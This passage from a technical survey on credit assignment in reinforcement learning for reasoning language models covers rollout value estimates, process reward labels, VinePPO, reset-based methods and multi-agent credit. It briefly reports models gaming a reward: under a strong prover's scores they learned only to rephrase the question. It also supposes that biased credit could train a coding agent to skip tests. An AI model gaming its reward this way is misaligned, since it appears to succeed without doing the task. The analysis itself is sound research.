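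The bias comes from treating different states as the same. A signature counts the agent's reasoning steps but leaves out their content. Suppose that in half the attempts with one signature, the agent has understood the bug and will succeed 90% of the time whatever it does next, while in the other half it will succeed 10% of the time. If the agent runs a script next in 80% of the attempts where it has understood the bug and 20% of the others, attempts that run the script will succeed 74% of the time and the rest 26%, even though the script makes no difference. More attempts would not correct this error.

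Yao and colleagues pool attempts similarly in GRAFT, which joins them into a graph and passes the final rewards backward through it. The estimate of a state's value can then use attempts that only joined its path later. They prove that the resulting credit has no more error than GRPO's, but the proof uses the true value of each state, so it doesn't cover errors from merging different states. GRAFT can merge states whose texts are similar but not identical, which finds more matches but risks more of these errors.

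### Sampling the end of an attempt again

In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) keep the first 90% of each attempt's reasoning, sample eight continuations from that single point, and replace the attempt's reward with the continuations' average reward. GRPO then compares these averages within the group.

Running several continuations from near the end of a rollout is meant to remove the luck in the final guess. When Qian and colleagues took short, correct solutions to hard problems and cut them off at the 90% mark, the continuations were right only 74% of the time on average. Each continuation is short, so running eight of them roughly doubles the computation spent on rollouts.

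Double-rollout training raised a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model's score on the 2026 AIME problems from 89.6% to 95.4%, while GRPO raised it to 91.5%. Giving GRPO 128 attempts per problem instead of 16 required eight times as much computation per training step but raised the score only to 91.9%. The extra computation therefore helped more when used to evaluate existing attempts than to produce new ones.

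The size of the benefit is less certain. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the lead over GRPO is just over one problem. For a second model, the lead was only one percentage point. For each model, Qian and colleagues also chose the saved version that scored highest on the AIME problems themselves.

Two continuations gave 94.6%, and 16 did no better than eight. The position of the cut mattered more than the number of continuations. Keeping 25% of the reasoning or less made the model worse than before training, because the average over continuations then mostly measures how hard the problem is. Keeping 99% gave 90.6%, because the text often already contains the answer at that point.

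The averaged reward estimates the value of the reasoning up to the cut, but training applies it to the whole attempt. A wrong final guess after promising reasoning would get positive credit. To prevent this, the method replaces any such attempt with one of its correct continuations. Lucky correct guesses stay in the training data with their lower reward. Because the method replaces only wrong attempts, the model no longer trains on a fair sample of its own attempts. The update is therefore a biased estimate of the policy gradient, even though each average is an unbiased estimate of the value at its starting point.

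## Bias from the policy that continues the trajectory

A rollout measures how well one particular policy does after an action. If $\mu$ is the continuation policy, the average of many rollouts approaches $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$. If we want the action's value under a different policy, $\pi$, the expected squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{Q} - Q^{\pi})^2\big] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\mu}(G)}{K} + \big(Q^{\mu} - Q^{\pi}\big)^2$$

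More rollouts shrink only the first part.

Suppose a stronger model finishes the coding agent's rollouts. It watches the service after every deployment and repairs most of what breaks, so untested deployments end well 90% of the time and tested ones 95%. Skipping the tests now appears to lower the probability of a good outcome by 0.05 instead of 0.5. With nine rollouts of the untested deployment, random error contributes 0.9 × 0.1/9 = 0.01 to the expected squared error, and the bias contributes (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36. Running a million rollouts would remove almost all of the random error but would not reduce the bias.

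A weak model can also shrink the difference. If it misreads the test reports, tested deployments might succeed only 35% of the time and untested ones 30%, again a gap of 0.05. In a conversation, the user simulator also affects the continuation and can introduce the same kind of bias.

### Value and correctness

The clearest evidence of this bias comes from mathematics, where researchers have used rollouts to decide whether a step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. One solution divides by 3 and 7 and then treats the remaining 481 as prime. But 481 = 13 × 37, so the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40. A capable model continuing from that step may check 481 again, notice the mistake and answer 40, which gives the step a high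 value even though it is false. Conversely, a correct step on a hard problem can have a value near zero because the model never manages to finish.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use the term "process reward model" for models that classify steps as correct or incorrect, and others for models that predict the chance of a correct final answer. These two measures can differ after the first mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a partial solution as erroneous from its first error onwards, but the chance of a correct final answer can rise again as soon as the model generating the solution identifies the error.

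### Labeling steps with rollouts

Training a process reward model used to require people to mark every step of many solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with rollouts:

1. Take a problem with a known answer and a model's solution, split into steps.
2. From the end of each step, let a "completer" model finish the solution several times.
3. Compare each final answer with the known one.
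4. Turn the results into a label for the step.

The label can be soft or hard. If $a_k$ is the answer of rollout $k$ and $a^*$ is the known answer, the two labels are:

$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*], \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \max_{k}\, \mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*]$$

The soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed, which is the estimator $\hat{Q}$ with the completer as the continuation policy. The hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds. Wang and colleagues ran eight rollouts per step with a 7-billion-parameter completer to label about 440,000 solutions. They trained their model on the hard labels, which worked with standard language-model training without changes.

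A hard label depends heavily on the number of rollouts, $K$. If the completer succeeds with probability $p$ after a step, the label is 1 with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.1$ and $K = 8$, that probability is 57%.

| Completer's success rate after the step | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
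| 30% | 76% | 94% | 99.7% | 100% |

A hard label marks a step correct if any rollout from it reaches the right answer, so more rollouts can make the label less accurate. If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, 64 rollouts will almost always label that step correct. Wang and colleagues labeled 160 steps of school problems by hand and compared these labels with ones from a 70-billion-parameter completer. Hard labels agreed with the human labels 86% of the time at four rollouts and less often beyond that. Soft labels, which record the fraction of rollouts that succeed, kept getting closer to the human labels as rollouts were added.

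### Rollouts, a judge and people compared

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), published by Alibaba's Qwen team in January 2025, reports a less favorable comparison. The team trained 7-billion-parameter process reward models on labels from three sources. They labeled the steps of 860,000 solutions using eight rollouts per step, then had a 72-billion-parameter language model judge each step of the same solutions directly. The human labels came from PRM800K, a public dataset, and covered 264,000 solutions.

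One test was ProcessBench, in which a model must find the first wrong step of a solution or conclude that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. In the other test, the model picked the best of eight solutions and was scored only on the final answer.

| Source of labels | F1 on school problems (GSM8K) | F1 on very hard problems (Omni-MATH) | Average F1 over four sets | Best of eight |
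|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

On school problems, rollout labels gave the best error detection. On the hardest set, the model trained on rollout labels accepted 54% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 95% for the model trained on the judge's labels. One would expect this gap if the completer often failed after correct steps in hard problems.

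The order reverses in the last column. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the many solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. They checked solutions by hand and found this more often on harder problems. A model that detects the wrong step scores the solution lower and may select one with a wrong answer instead. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the model trained on human labels detected an average of 38% of the errors, while one trained on Math-Shepherd's public rollout labels detected 4%.

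The reversal is small, with only one percentage point separating the three models. All three did worse than a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. The scoring rule also disadvantaged rollout labels because it multiplied the scores of all the steps. If the chance of success is 0.8 after every step, a five-step solution scores $0.8^5 = 0.33$ and a ten-step one $0.8^{10} = 0.11$, although both are equally likely to succeed. For models trained on rollout labels, using only the last step's score worked better.

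Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This consensus filter removed about 60% of the data. A model trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels.

They also tried requiring more than one success in eight before labeling a step correct, and each increase in the threshold made the results worse. That makes sense if the labels are meant to measure correctness, because a low success rate after a correct step often means that the rest of the problem is hard. But the filter relies on a much larger model's judgment, so its success doesn't show that rollouts alone are enough to correct errors in the labels.

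### Where the completer goes wrong

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to clean up rollout labels without using a larger model as a judge. They first compared the labels from four completers with human labels for the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench. Rollouts that placed the first error too early had underestimated a correct step, while those that placed it too late had overestimated a wrong one.

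Underestimation occurred mostly on problems that the completer rarely solved when starting from scratch. For a strong mathematics model from the Qwen family, overestimation occurred mostly on problems it usually solved, where it could recover from mistakes in the steps it was given. For a Llama model, overestimation was spread more evenly. Ding and colleagues conclude that the completer's ability must match the problem's difficulty.

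SCAN therefore keeps problems that the completer solves fairly often and treats solutions with the right answer as correct throughout. For the others, it uses rollouts to locate the first error. It gives soft labels to the last two steps before that point, because the true error is often slightly earlier, and divides each label by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, up to a maximum of 1:

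$$y_t = \min\left(\frac{\hat{Q}_t}{\hat{V}(s_0)},\; 1\right)$$

If the completer solves a problem 40% of the time both from the start and after a step, the step gets a label of 1 instead of 0.4. If its success rate falls to 10% after the step, the label is 0.25. Dividing by the starting success rate compares the step with what the completer could already do, much as an advantage does by subtraction.

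The share of wrongly labeled solutions fell from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama model and from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen model. Some of this reduction presumably comes from leaving out hard problems. A process reward model trained on 101,000 solutions, labeled by a completer with only 1.5 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as the Qwen team's model trained on human labels. But because SCAN accepts solutions with the right answer as correct, it cannot detect a wrong step inside one, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge.

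Xie and colleagues addressed rollouts that succeed by correcting the step they are supposed to evaluate. A second language model checks every successful rollout for a later step that explicitly revises the step in question. If it finds one, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. With rollouts from a general 7-billion-parameter model, this raised agreement with human labels from 61.0% to 68.2%.

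Using a stronger completer did not make up for omitting this check. Without it, labels from a general model with 32 billion parameters agreed with human labels 63.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for labels from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters.

On ProcessBench, the correction raised the average F1 from 30.4 to 44.3, and several rounds of retraining then raised it to 57.4. During this retraining, the process reward model's own score replaced any label that differed strongly from it. The false claim that 481 is prime scored 88.9 out of 100 with the original labels, 42.6 after the correction, and 35.8 after the retraining.

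Checking rollouts for corrections helps only with overestimated steps. When a rollout fails, we can't tell whether the original step or a later one caused the failure, so Xie and colleagues relied on the retraining to deal with underestimated steps.

Long reasoning makes labeling less reliable because the model corrects itself more often. Labeling also takes more compute because each rollout takes longer. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) ran eight rollouts from each of nearly a million steps, which took about 23,040 hours of A100 GPU time, or about 83 seconds per step.

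They also labeled 1,000 solutions with two different completers, which gave the same hard label to only 79% of the steps, with less agreement on longer solutions. Some of this disagreement is random. When a step's success rate is 10%, two sets of eight rollouts from the same completer give different hard labels 49% of the time.

They instead had OpenAI's o1 judge the steps. A step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, and one that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach counts as correct. Human reviewers accepted 96.3% of o1's labels but only 66.8% of GPT-4o's, so this approach depends on a strong judge. They trained two process reward models on the same solutions, one with o1's labels and the other with rollout labels. When choosing among 64 candidate solutions to each MATH500 problem, the model trained on o1's labels picked a correct answer 78.6% of the time, compared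 with 76.0% for the other.

### Why training needs the current policy's values

Xie and colleagues argue that a step's correctness should not depend on which policy continues from it. This is right for a model that checks solutions, but policy-gradient training needs $Q^{\pi}$ or $A^{\pi}$, which depend on the current policy by definition. If that policy completes the rollouts, the estimate has no continuation bias.

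A step loses no reward for being wrong if the policy always repairs it, and gains none for being correct if the policy cannot build on it. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal et al., 2024) adds that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer. Penalizing all of these steps could make the model worse at finding an answer.

Similarly, if the coding agent learned to repair broken deployments reliably, skipping the tests would reduce its reward only slightly, and the credit should reflect that. If the outages before each repair matter, the reward has to penalize them, because more accurate credit can't add a penalty that the reward leaves out.

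Rollouts from the current policy estimate the value of each step, but those values must still be turned into credit. *ProcessThinker* (2026), a method for models that reason about video, has the model in training continue from each step, measures how often it succeeds, and averages these success rates over the whole answer. An answer with success rates of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 after its three steps would average 0.53, and so would one with 0.2, 0.4 and 1. Crediting each step with the change in value would distinguish them, because the success rate falls from 0.8 to 0 at the last step of the first answer and rises throughout the second.

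### Rollouts from an outdated policy

A policy changes with every update, so rollouts go out of date. A training system may keep its processors busy by generating text with an older copy of the model while it updates the newest one. Suppose the older coding agent often ignored failed tests, so that testing first succeeded only 40% of the time. The current agent responds to them and succeeds 80% of the time. Rollouts from the older agent would give an estimate of 0.1 for the benefit of testing over immediate deployment, which is now 0.5.

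The usual correction multiplies each action's contribution by $\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$, the ratio of its probabilities under the new and old policies. This accounts for how often each policy takes the action, but the return still comes from a trajectory that the old policy continued, a problem that *COPC* (2026) calls "advantage staleness".

An exact correction would also multiply the return by the ratios for all the later tokens. If each of 1,000 later tokens were just 1% more likely under the new policy, the product would be about 21,000, so a few rollouts would dominate the estimate. COPC instead limits the ratios and uses them to weight the step-by-step changes in a critic's predictions, which adds some bias but reduces variance. On mathematics with tools and on search tasks, it improved performance while keeping each training step 1.7 times as fast as in ordinary PPO,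 which waits for fresh data. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), such corrections cannot make arbitrarily old data equivalent to fresh data.

### Choosing a different policy on purpose

Setlur and colleagues deliberately use another policy, which they call a prover, to judge progress. They add its advantage to the ordinary credit, with a weight $\alpha$:

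$$\Psi_t = Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)$$

If the prover is the current policy itself, the extra term does not change the direction of the expected gradient. $A^{\pi}$ and $Q^{\pi}$ give the same expected gradient, so adding $\alpha A^{\pi}$ only multiplies that gradient by $1 + \alpha$. Better estimates of the policy's own advantages can still reduce noise.

A different prover can help when the current policy almost always fails, because that policy's own advantages are then close to zero for nearly every step. But a very strong prover's advantages are also close to zero, because it succeeds from almost anywhere. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps with a strong prover's $Q$ values, the trained models only rephrased the question. The prover could solve the problem just as well after the rephrasing, so every rephrasing got a high score.

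Letting the policy try $K$ times and keeping the best attempt gives a prover of intermediate strength. If the policy succeeds with probability $Q$, this "best-of-$K$" prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q)^K$, assuming it can recognize a correct answer. This is also the expected value of a hard label from $K$ rollouts, so the label is an unbiased estimate of the prover's value.

If the policy succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% of the time after another, the gap with a single attempt is 20 percentage points. With four attempts, the chances of at least one success are 34% and 76%, a gap of 42 points. With 64 attempts, both chances are almost 100%, so there is almost no gap.

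The experiments followed this pattern. When a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters used a prover's advantages to guide its search for solutions, a best-of-4 prover worked better than a best-of-2 or best-of-32 prover. A 27-billion-parameter model gained more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from one its own size. During reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter prover gave the best results for policies with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. This prover stayed fixed throughout training and continued to help after the policies had become better than it was.

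The added term makes the gradient a biased estimate of the direction that raises the policy's own success rate, so the steps that help the prover have to be roughly the same ones that help the policy. If a prover were so good at emergency repairs that it did better after deploying untested code, a large enough $\alpha$ would train the coding agent to skip the tests, even though the agent couldn't make those repairs.

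### Horizons cut short

Stopping a rollout early also changes what it measures. Suppose we stop after $H$ steps, in state $s_H$, and add an estimate $\hat{V}(s_H)$ of the reward still to come. The bias is the average error of that estimate:

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\hat{V}(s_H) - V^{\mu}(s_H)\big]$$

Many training systems score an unfinished answer as wrong, which sets $\hat{V}(s_H)$ to 0. This penalizes steps that lead to long solutions. An approach that succeeds 60% of the time and always finishes within the limit scores 0.6. An approach that would succeed 80% of the time with no limit, but runs over the limit in half of those successes, scores only 0.4. That value is right if the same limit applies when people use the model, but too low if the model will have room to finish.

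The effect is strongest on hard problems. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that over 75% of answers to AIME problems exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% for the easier MATH500. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off roughly 40% of answers at the start of training. For about the first 100 training steps, the model mainly learned to finish within the limit, and the accuracy of its finished answers began to improve only after that.

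In GRPO, an error in one answer's reward also affects the credit given to the other answers in its group. An answer that would have been right but ran out of tokens lowers the group's mean reward, so the correct answers that finished get more credit. *DLER* (2025) found that shorter token limits also increased the variance of the rewards, and attributed biased advantages and lower accuracy to combining truncation with GRPO. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole training batch instead of each group's made training more stable and restored accuracy.

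Leaving unfinished rollouts out of the average removes the penalty but can bias the estimate upwards. In the example above, 40 of every 100 rollouts of the longer approach succeed within the limit. If all 20 failures also exceed it, the average includes only successes, so the estimated success rate is 100%.

The alternative is to let a critic estimate the rest, as Tesauro and Galperin did in backgammon. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes a recent version, T-PPO, which computes advantages from partial rollouts so training can proceed before the model finishes writing. The bias then depends on how well the critic judges unfinished answers.

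Early stopping can also make an action look better than it is if its harm comes late. A service with a slow memory leak would count as working in a rollout that ends an hour after deployment, even if it crashes the next day.

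## What rollout-based credit achieves in training

Better credit estimates may not produce better models, because the rollouts use computation that could have gone into more training. VinePPO is the most direct test of whether they do, because it changes only how PPO, the standard method with a critic, calculates credit.

### Rollouts in place of a critic

VinePPO samples ordinary solutions to train on and splits each one into steps. At the start of every step, the current model finishes the solution $K$ times, nine by default, and the share of right answers is the estimated value $\hat{V}$. The credit for a step is:

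$$\hat{A}(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,\hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1, and the reward $r$ is zero until the last step. The credit for any earlier step is therefore the change in the estimated success rate, and every token in the step receives that credit. Zhang's survey instead gives VinePPO's credit as the final reward minus $\hat{V}(s_t)$. That formula is also correct on average, but it includes random variation from all the later tokens, variation that the rollouts are meant to remove.

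The rollouts serve only to estimate values. VinePPO doesn't train on their text, because it has no step-by-step credit for them.

One example problem gives $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. The model's solution tried to find $f(x)$ when $x = 4$, but it needed the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$. That step got a credit of −0.6. The steps that carried out the mistaken plan got 0 because the solution was already bound to fail.

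The noise is visible in another example, a correct solution that combined two fractions. One routine step got −0.3 and the next got +0.4, although Kazemnejad and colleagues saw no real error or insight in either. With nine rollouts per value, a chance error in estimating the value between the two steps can easily produce such a pair of scores.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, DeepSeekMath (7 billion parameters) and RhoMath (1.1 billion), separately on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school problems. Each method trained the model on 64 solutions per problem. The researchers tuned PPO's settings extensively and used the same settings for VinePPO.

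VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and three other methods. Its lead was larger on MATH. It also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy, which is useful because hard problems with checkable answers are scarce.

VinePPO makes two changes to PPO at once. PPO worked best with λ set to 1, where credit is the observed reward minus the critic's prediction. VinePPO replaces the critic's prediction with a rollout estimate and the observed reward with the estimated value after the step. A run with only the first change would have shown how much each change contributed.

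### Where the critic failed

To compare the two kinds of value estimate, Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 rollouts from each step and used the average as a reference. They counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 0.05 of the reference. For the larger model on MATH, the critic's accuracy rose gradually to 65% during training, while estimates from nine rollouts were accurate 70 to 90% of the time throughout.

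Nine rollouts still give an imprecise estimate where the outcome is uncertain. If the reference value is 0.5, the closest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9, and both are off by more than 0.05. The high accuracy must come from the many steps after which the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

A second test matters more for training. The model wrote five possible next steps from the same point, and each method had to identify the one with the highest reference value. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance (one in five). Estimates from nine rollouts were right much more often.

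PPO's critic looked well trained by the usual measure, with its predictions explaining 70 to 90% of the variation in the reference values. A critic can score well on that measure if its predictions separate easy problems from hard ones, even if they don't separate good steps from bad ones within a problem.

The critic's errors grew towards the end of a solution, while the rollouts' errors shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic memorizes common openings and is less accurate on the more varied text that follows. Late in a solution, the text so far largely determines the answer, so most rollouts reach the same one.

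### Slower steps, faster training

A solution with eight steps needs 72 rollouts, which together contain about 40 times as many tokens as the solution. Training slowed by a much smaller factor, because generating short texts in bulk is fast. For the smaller model, an average training step on MATH took 380 seconds, compared with 80 for PPO. For the larger model, it took 583 seconds, compared with 312.

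VinePPO made up for its slower steps by learning more from each one. With the smaller model, it reached PPO's best MATH accuracy in nine times fewer steps, and Kazemnejad and colleagues measured it as 3.0 times faster overall. With the larger model, it took 2.8 times fewer steps and 1.51 times less time. The larger model's figures agree with its average step times, but the smaller model's don't, since nine times fewer steps, each taking 4.75 times as long, would make training about 1.9 times faster.

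Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained the smaller model with one, three and nine rollouts per value, and accuracy rose with each increase. More rollouts made each step slower but training faster overall. Even a single rollout worked, although the credit can then only be −1, 0 or +1.

These timings compare VinePPO with PPO, which uses time and memory to train a critic, including 112 gigabytes of memory for the larger model's critic. GRPO needs neither a critic nor extra rollouts, so it could have trained on many more solutions in the same time. Kazemnejad and colleagues argue that an already capable model gains more from accurate updates than from more samples. Training GRPO for the same number of hours would have tested this.

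### Returning to the step that went wrong

VinePPO runs equally many rollouts from every step, although most steps change the success rate very little. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, concentrate on one point in a failed solution:

1. Sample solutions until one fails.
2. Pick a step in the failed solution and delete everything from that step on.
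3. Sample four continuations from the remaining text.
4. Compare their rewards with one another, as GRPO does, and give credit only to the new text.

The model also trains on four ordinary solutions to the same problem. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) selects the step in the failed solution at random. In Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), the model reads its own failed solution and identifies the first wrong step.

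Unlike VinePPO's rollouts, these continuations are used as training data. The average of their four rewards estimates the value at the reset point, and every token in a continuation gets the same credit, measured relative to that average. The method is essentially GRPO started from the reset point rather than from the prompt.

Samanta and colleagues leave the failed solution out of the four ordinary ones, aiming to keep those a random sample. But dropping the first failure biases the sample towards success. If the model solves a problem half the time, about 62% of the four ordinary solutions will succeed on average.

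#### Why the reset point should matter

The theoretical argument builds on conservative policy iteration, a method that Sham Kakade and John Langford introduced in 2002. It samples states that the current policy $\pi$ visits, estimates action values there with rollouts, and finds the policy $\pi^+$ that takes the best action in each state. It then moves only part of the way towards that policy:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha\,\pi^{+}$$

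The step size $\alpha$ has to be small because changing the policy also changes which states it reaches, and the estimates may not hold there.

Suppose a state counts as improvable if some action has an advantage of at least $\tau$, and let $p$ be the share of visited states that are improvable. Samanta and colleagues prove these guarantees for a single update, leaving out factors that both methods share:

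| Reset points | Rollouts needed | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Random | $1/(\tau^2 p^2)$ | $\tau^2 p^2/8$ |
| Improvable states only | $1/\tau^2$ | $\tau^2 p/16$ |

Random resets include many states where no action is much better than the policy's usual one. If only a fraction $p$ of states are improvable, this reduces the average gain from $\tau$ to $\tau p$. The noise stays the same, so detecting the gain takes $1/p^2$ times as many rollouts. A policy that changes only in improvable states also has less effect on which states it reaches later, which allows a larger $\alpha$. If one state in ten is improvable, targeting those states takes a hundredth as many rollouts and guarantees five times the improvement.

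The proof assumes a perfect test for improvable states, whereas SRPO relies on the model's own estimate. The proof also compares guaranteed minimum improvements, so the gap between the actual improvements could be larger or smaller.

#### Results on reasoning and code

Samanta and colleagues trained two models on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. SRPO had the best result on seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B and on six with OLMo-3-7B. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three training runs.

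| Model and benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | Random resets | Self-located resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, olympiad problems | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 65.8% | 66.1% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Qwen, physics | 26.6% | 26.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| OLMo, CommonsenseQA | 72.2% | 72.3% | 56.9% | 74.8% |
| OLMo, physics | 45.4% | 42.3% | 33.9% | 54.5% |

On CommonsenseQA and physics, random resets gave Qwen most of the benefit of self-located resets but made OLMo worse than it was before training. Samanta and colleagues nonetheless describe random resets as comparable to GRPO. Standard deviations between runs were as high as 26 percentage points.

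None of the methods improved Qwen on olympiad problems, the kind it had trained on, so its gains in other subjects may have little to do with better mathematics. They could come partly from learning the required format of writing one short step at a time.

In the coding test, the models were trained and tested on the same 383 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but with different test cases. SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than GRPO or RRPO, apparently measured in training steps. SRPO took about 1.5 times as many hours as GRPO for the same number of steps, partly because the continuations can't start until the model has located the error. Measured in hours, the speed-up would be roughly 1.3 to 2 times.

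Samanta and colleagues checked the chosen reset points against a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the resets left the error in the text. At least one of the four continuations succeeded after 16.3% of those resets, compared with 28.7% of the resets that removed the error. The share of reset groups with four equal rewards, which produce no credit, fell from 87.5% in the first round of training to 65.6% in the last.

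### Replacing one message in a team

When several agents work on a task, the reward depends on all their messages. C3, the method that Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) present in *Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in LLM Collaboration*, evaluates one message at a time. It freezes the transcript before the message, samples $N$ alternatives for it, and lets a fixed copy of the team finish the task after each one. If every alternative gets the same number of rollouts and $\bar{R}_j$ is the average reward after alternative $j$, its credit is:

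$$\hat{A}_j = \bar{R}_j - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \bar{R}_k$$

The second term is a leave-one-out baseline, the average for the other alternatives. If four alternatives average 1, 1, 0 and 0, the first gets 1 − 1/3 = +0.67 and the last gets 0 − 2/3 = −0.67.

In the experiments, one agent wrote a plan and a second wrote the answer, with the same model playing both roles. For each problem, C3 sampled two plans and four answers per plan. C3 credits a plan by comparing the average reward of its four answers with that of the other plan's answers, so the credit is a rollout estimate with $K = 4$. An answer needs no rollout because it ends the task, so C3 credits it by comparing its reward with those of the other three answers to the same plan.

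For each problem, C3 therefore scored eight answers and generated 10 messages. The two main alternatives, MAPPO and MAGRPO (team versions of PPO and GRPO), also scored eight answers but generated 16 messages. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Model and benchmark | MAPPO | MAGRPO | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 69.3% | 74.5% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 92.9% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
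| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 63.8% | 64.7% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 85.2% | 85.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, MBPP+ (code) | 5.4% | 6.4% | 8.0% |

The eight-percentage-point lead on MATH500 disappeared with the weaker model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's ability limited the benefit of better credit assignment.

In ablations, sampling complete episodes instead of several answers to the same plan lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 86.5%, which supports comparing messages in the same context. Including the alternative being scored in the baseline average lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 89.2%. With equal numbers of rollouts, this change only rescales the credit, halving it for plans and cutting it by a quarter for answers. The drop may therefore come from smaller updates rather than from a change in their direction.

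It is less clear that more accurate credit caused the gains. The correlation between C3's credit and reference advantages was only 0.27. Without the shared context, accuracy fell by four points, but the correlation fell only to 0.26.

### The case for cheaper credit

GRPO trains strong reasoning models even though it assigns credit uniformly. Zhang explains that a single written answer contains few critical decisions, so the noise stays manageable. For tasks with many turns, Zhang cites experiments in which agents trained this way fell into repetitive behavior.

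Rollouts take the most compute in these same tasks. For the software-engineering agents that averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, nine rollouts from every turn would mean 576 rollouts and about 38 million tokens, roughly 290 times as many tokens as the episode itself. Restoring the environment and running the tools would add more time. A less accurate estimate can be the better choice if it takes a small fraction of this compute and time.

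#### A critic that reads other attempts

An ordinary critic sees only the problem and the text so far. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also gives its critic other attempts at the same problem, each with its reward. The critic can learn from these attempts what a right answer looks like and where the model tends to go wrong. The attempts helped the critic more than the correct answer did, and doubling their number reduced its prediction loss by about 10%.

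The critic's input must not include both the attempt it is scoring and that attempt's reward. When Manvi and colleagues included both, the critic learned to output the reward at every token, which would make all the credit zero.

This method needs no rollouts from intermediate steps, but Manvi and colleagues used such rollouts to check its predictions. They ran eight rollouts from each of nine points in 16 attempts and compared the average results with the predictions of an ordinary critic and the new one. In the middle third of an attempt, the mean squared error was 0.29 for the ordinary critic and 0.12 for the new one. The ordinary critic was therefore less accurate there than a constant prediction of 0.5, which would have an error of at most 0.25.

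An estimate from three rollouts has an expected squared error of at most 0.25/3 = 0.083, so it would probably be at least as accurate as the new critic at those points. But the critic can estimate a value at every token without generating any text.

Manvi and colleagues tested the critic in training using a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 1,024 attempts per method. When λ is 0, PPO's credit is the change in the critic's prediction, which has the same form as VinePPO's credit.

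| Training method | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 72.4% |
| GRPO | 19.0% | 79.6% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.3% | 78.9% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.5% | 71.5% |
| PPO, new critic, λ = 0.99 | 16.6% | 79.8% |
| PPO, new critic, λ = 0 | 29.3% | 84.7% |

The new critic helped a lot only when the credit relied on it entirely. With λ near 1, the credit is mostly the observed reward, and a better critic makes little difference.

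The comparison with GRPO is unequal because the new method drew on many more scored attempts. Its critic had already trained on a large collection of them, with 32 per problem, and was also given other attempts at each of the 1,024 training problems. Manvi and colleagues kept the critic fixed during this short training run, but in longer training the policy would change and the critic might go out of date. They did not compare the method with VinePPO in training.

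#### Asking whether a step made progress

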